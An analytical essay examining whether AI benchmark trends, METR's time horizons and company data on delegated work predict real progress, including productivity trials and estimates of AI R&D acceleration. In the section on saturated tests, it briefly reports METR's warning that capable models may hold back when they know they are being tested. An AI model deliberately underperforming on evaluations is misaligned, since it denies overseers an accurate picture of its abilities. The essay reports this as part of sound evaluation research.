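METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption. They used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how difficulty rises with human time. Their model was better than METR's at predicting results left out of the fitting.

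Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time humans took over most of the range, but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both gains are tenfold. This means the chart distorts how capability grew, especially for models from the GPT-4 era, when horizons were a few minutes long. It matters less for forecasts made now, because the best models' horizons passed 30 minutes long ago. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But a similar flat stretch, or a steep one, could lie between 27 and 167 hours, and they recommend checking for this as METR adds longer tasks.

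The human times are uncertain. METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried such uncertainties through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

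Because growth is exponential, such errors have a limited effect on a forecast. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so if the 27-hour figure were wrong by that much, the forecast date for a one-month horizon would move by a little over four months at the current doubling time of 3.6 months. A 10% error in the doubling time would move the date by about one month. A doubling time of seven months would move it by nine months, so whether the recent pace lasts matters more than how accurately METR timed its contractors.

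ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might bias the doubling time. If so, those tasks were recorded as shorter than they would have been for the people who did the easy ones, and the horizon would seem to grow more slowly than it really did.

### What a saturated test can't rule out

Critics are right that a saturated benchmark is a poor measure of progress, but saturation also removes a reason for reassurance. When a model fails most of a hard test, evaluators have some evidence that it can't yet do that kind of work, and they lose that evidence once a model passes nearly all of it.

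METR (2026) ran into this problem in June, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to draw on other evidence, including past trends, information from Anthropic and the poor choices it had seen the model make on an open-ended research task. For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It used its own tests only as a supplement. When an outside evaluator runs out of hard tests, it depends more on the company it is evaluating.

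Harder tests are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two human timings for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR also warns that capable models may hold back when they know someone is testing them, so even a low score is becoming less reassuring.

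### A test made of paid jobs

Scores have also risen on a test made of real jobs, which suggests that benchmark scores are not rising only because the tasks are neat and easy to mark. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent succeeds when its work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

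This is the defenders' best evidence, because it directly answers the complaint about unrealistic tasks. It also shows that a low score can mislead about the near future. A reader who took 2.5% to mean that AI was nowhere near doing freelance work would have been badly wrong within 13 months. But the best model still fell short of the professional on most projects. Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most work, since the client has to describe the job well enough for a stranger to do it.

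## Whether high scores carry over to real work, and which measures forecasts should use

Randomizing when people may use AI is the most direct way to test whether it helps them with work that is harder to delegate than a freelance project.

### Trials with working programmers

METR ran an experiment from February to June 2025 and published it as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

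The best models of the time had a time horizon of about an hour, so they could do many hour-long test tasks, but they could still slow down an expert. Suppose a job takes a programmer 60 minutes, and an AI gets it right half the time. When the AI fails, the programmer does the job by hand. If giving instructions and checking the result take 20 minutes, the job takes 50 minutes on average with AI. If they take 40 minutes, it takes 70. METR's time horizon doesn't include the time spent on instructions and checking.

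The trial showed that AI could score well on benchmarks and still slow developers down, but it tested the tools of early 2025. In February, METR (2026) reported on a follow-up that had started the previous August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out no effect.

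METR thinks the real speedup was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

A trial can understate how much time AI saves if programmers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a programmer has eight five-hour tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time, and two 20-hour tasks on which it saves 90%. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 40, or by 50%. If the programmer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the researchers see a saving of only 10%.

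Some developers also left tasks unfinished when METR had forbidden AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the hardest ones, working without AI looked faster than it was. It is harder to tell which way other problems biased the results. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put people off for reasons unrelated to AI, and programmers who ran several agents at once struggled to report the time spent on each task. Time saved can also exaggerate the benefit. A programmer who would never have spent 20 hours on a task without AI hasn't gained 18 hours by doing it in two.

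### More code than software

Even if AI saves a lot of coding time, it may lead to little extra software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

The extra code may still have been useful, since coding is only part of the work behind a release. Suppose it makes up 36% of that work. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and nothing else speeds up, the total time falls by 23% and releases rise by 30%. Even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. The 36% is an illustration, chosen to fit, but it shows why a forecaster can't convert a gain on coding tests directly into a gain in output. The 56% limit holds only as long as people still do the other 64% of the work at the old speed.

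### Delegated work inside OpenAI

AI companies can see how often agents finish the tasks that staff give them. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated these rates for its own researchers, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In October, agents needed no human intervention to complete 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

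OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report (2026), which gave similar figures in September, used an AI system to judge whether each task succeeded and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the November figures rest on the same method, the more tasks OpenAI left out, the further the reported success rate could be from the true one. For example, if 28 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 32 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain, the reported rate is 47% (28 of 60), but the true rate could be anything from 28% to 68%.

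Unlike scores on a benchmark with fixed tasks, the figures also depend on what researchers choose to delegate. If half the tasks were monitoring and half were inference code, the success rates above would give an overall rate of 52%. If monitoring grew to three quarters of the tasks, the overall rate would rise to about 66% without the agents improving at either. OpenAI did see notable growth in the use of agents for monitoring between January and August, but its researchers also began to delegate longer and more ambitious tasks, which would push success rates down.

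Unassisted success rates also miss some of the help that agents give. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. An agent that needs one correction in an afternoon can still be very useful. OpenAI announced in the same report that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its definition includes the words "under human direction", which are an important qualification given the success rates.

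OpenAI's other figures mostly measure how much AI is used. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that by mid-August OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and that by November some researchers were using as much as $23,000 worth of AI a day. OpenAI expects research progress to lag behind these figures.

### Twelve minutes or two hours

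To compare benchmark-based forecasts with company data, the writer Ramez Naam converts ECI scores into METR-style time horizons. The result for the best models on September 1 is 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times Naam's estimate for real work inside OpenAI and 177 times the estimate for Google, which implies estimates of about 12 and nine minutes, respectively.

Twelve minutes may seem impossible to reconcile with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. But 80% is a much stricter standard, and success falls only slowly as tasks get longer. Treating OpenAI's two groups of tasks as three-hour and six-hour tasks, and drawing METR's logistic curve through both points, gives these rough horizons:

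| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 141 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The bottom row is a long extrapolation, from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes, but it is close to Naam's estimate. The table also shows that the trend depends heavily on the choice of success rate. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third. Naam's complaint that real-world horizons are growing far more slowly than forecast concerns the 80% figure, and the 50% figure from the same company supports it much less.

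Naam considers three objections: that the ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some real tasks are impossible.

The objection to the ECI has some merit. METR never measured an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Its figure of 27 hours is for 50% success, and the resemblance is a coincidence. If success falls off as steeply as in the earlier worked example (b = 0.6), a 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of about five and a half hours, which is 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam's comparison of matching models gives similar ratios, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The headline figure of 133 is therefore probably several times too high as a measure of how far benchmarks overstate a given model's ability, but the gap is still around thirtyfold.

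A lead for Anthropic is unlikely to explain a factor of 33, which is five doublings, or 18 months at METR's current rate. nostalgebraist (2024) writes that Anthropic only recently caught up with OpenAI on the ECI, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that was still growing in November 2026.

Impossible tasks could explain much more of Naam's gap. People ask agents for things that nobody could do, because a file is missing or the idea was wrong, while benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If 15% of the tasks given to the agent in the earlier example were impossible, it would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would drop from 26 minutes to five, while its 50% horizon would drop only from 128 minutes to 85, even though the agent was as capable as before. To know how much of the gap comes from impossible tasks, OpenAI would have to give people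 a sample of the same tasks and record how often they fail.

METR (2026) had warned of large gaps in January, before Naam's essay. It noted that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Benchmarks also leave out work that will stay difficult for longer, because developers favour tasks at the edge of what models can do. On SWE-Lancer, a test made from paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a job and a model's success, although price should roughly track the hours required.

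Naam's argument is strong against anyone who reads METR's chart as showing how long a job AI can take over. It is weaker against the AI Futures Project's latest forecast. That forecast relies on evidence from Anthropic, which has published much less about delegated work than OpenAI has.

### Measuring the acceleration itself

Many forecasts depend on whether AI is speeding up AI research, and METR tried to measure that at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, held about 15 interviews and examined internal records, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the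 current acceleration.

This is close to the outcome forecasters want, but the main number outsiders can examine again comes from benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. Lewis's complaint that scores have no fixed unit therefore applies here too.

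METR based its conclusion on more than the index. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic and kept control of its conclusions, which is a reason to take them seriously, but outsiders still can't check them.

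The faster pace has another possible explanation. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their speed of progress on the ECI once, OpenAI in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic in late 2025. If reasoning models had caused one doubling and AI assistance another, the leading edge should now be advancing about four times as fast as at first, and it isn't. Anthropic's acceleration may therefore come from the same one-time change in training methods, a year later. dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that METR's chart also fits a jump when Anthropic's Mythos models appeared, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

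METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It thinks AI is the main reason for the fast pace now, but readers can't see its reasons.

The difference matters because a one-time change would not compound. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more productive researchers' labour must have become if AI did cause the doubling. Capabilities grow through better methods and more computing power. If computing power isn't growing any faster, methods must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of labour, so labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Allowing for new ideas getting harder to find, Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten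 times.

Anthropic's staff gave an average of 12 times in informal polls. The match, which Cotra finds surprisingly good, should not count for much. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report (METR 2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial had also thought they were faster when they were slower. Still, the assessment changed the views of people who had expected much less. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

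### What each side would forecast from

Naam wants forecasters to start from companies' records of real work, and every major developer to publish them. These records cover the messy tasks that benchmarks omit. But companies decide what to release and how to define success, and the tasks change from month to month.

Other critics would demand more reliability. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% success a low bar and notes that there are no data at 95% or 99%. METR's 80% figures don't make up for this, because they come from the same fitted curve as the 50% figures, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains. With b = 0.6, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would imply a 99% horizon of eight minutes, but that estimate would depend almost entirely on the curve's assumed shape. Measuring a 99% horizon directly would be difficult, because if even 1% of the tasks were faulty, no agent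 could score above 99%.

A simple model from the AI Futures Project starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. This brings the forecast closer to real work, but nobody knows the starting value. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, used a median of 2. METR's follow-up trial suggested a lower bound of about 1.04, and an Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4. Going from 1.04 to 4 takes 6.2 doublings of the uplift minus one, so if each doubling took six months, the choice of starting value would move the forecast by about three years. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic for basic details, including the wording of the survey question.

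Revenue is useful evidence because customers are paying for something they expect to use. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so as Anthropic became a larger share of the total, combined growth could speed up without either company growing faster. Prices and competition also affect revenue, so it is a rough guide to what the models can do.

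Pretraining loss, the error a model makes when it predicts text during the first stage of training, can be measured without test questions. METR examined OpenAI's figures in late November and found a recent acceleration. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objected that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, so the jump could be a backlog of ordinary research taking effect at once. Loss also resembles paid work less than a coding test does, and nobody has shown how much a given drop in loss adds to what a model can do on the job.

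Defenders of benchmark trends would keep the ECI and the time horizon because both allow comparisons across several years of models, whereas OpenAI's published success rates on delegated work begin in January 2026.
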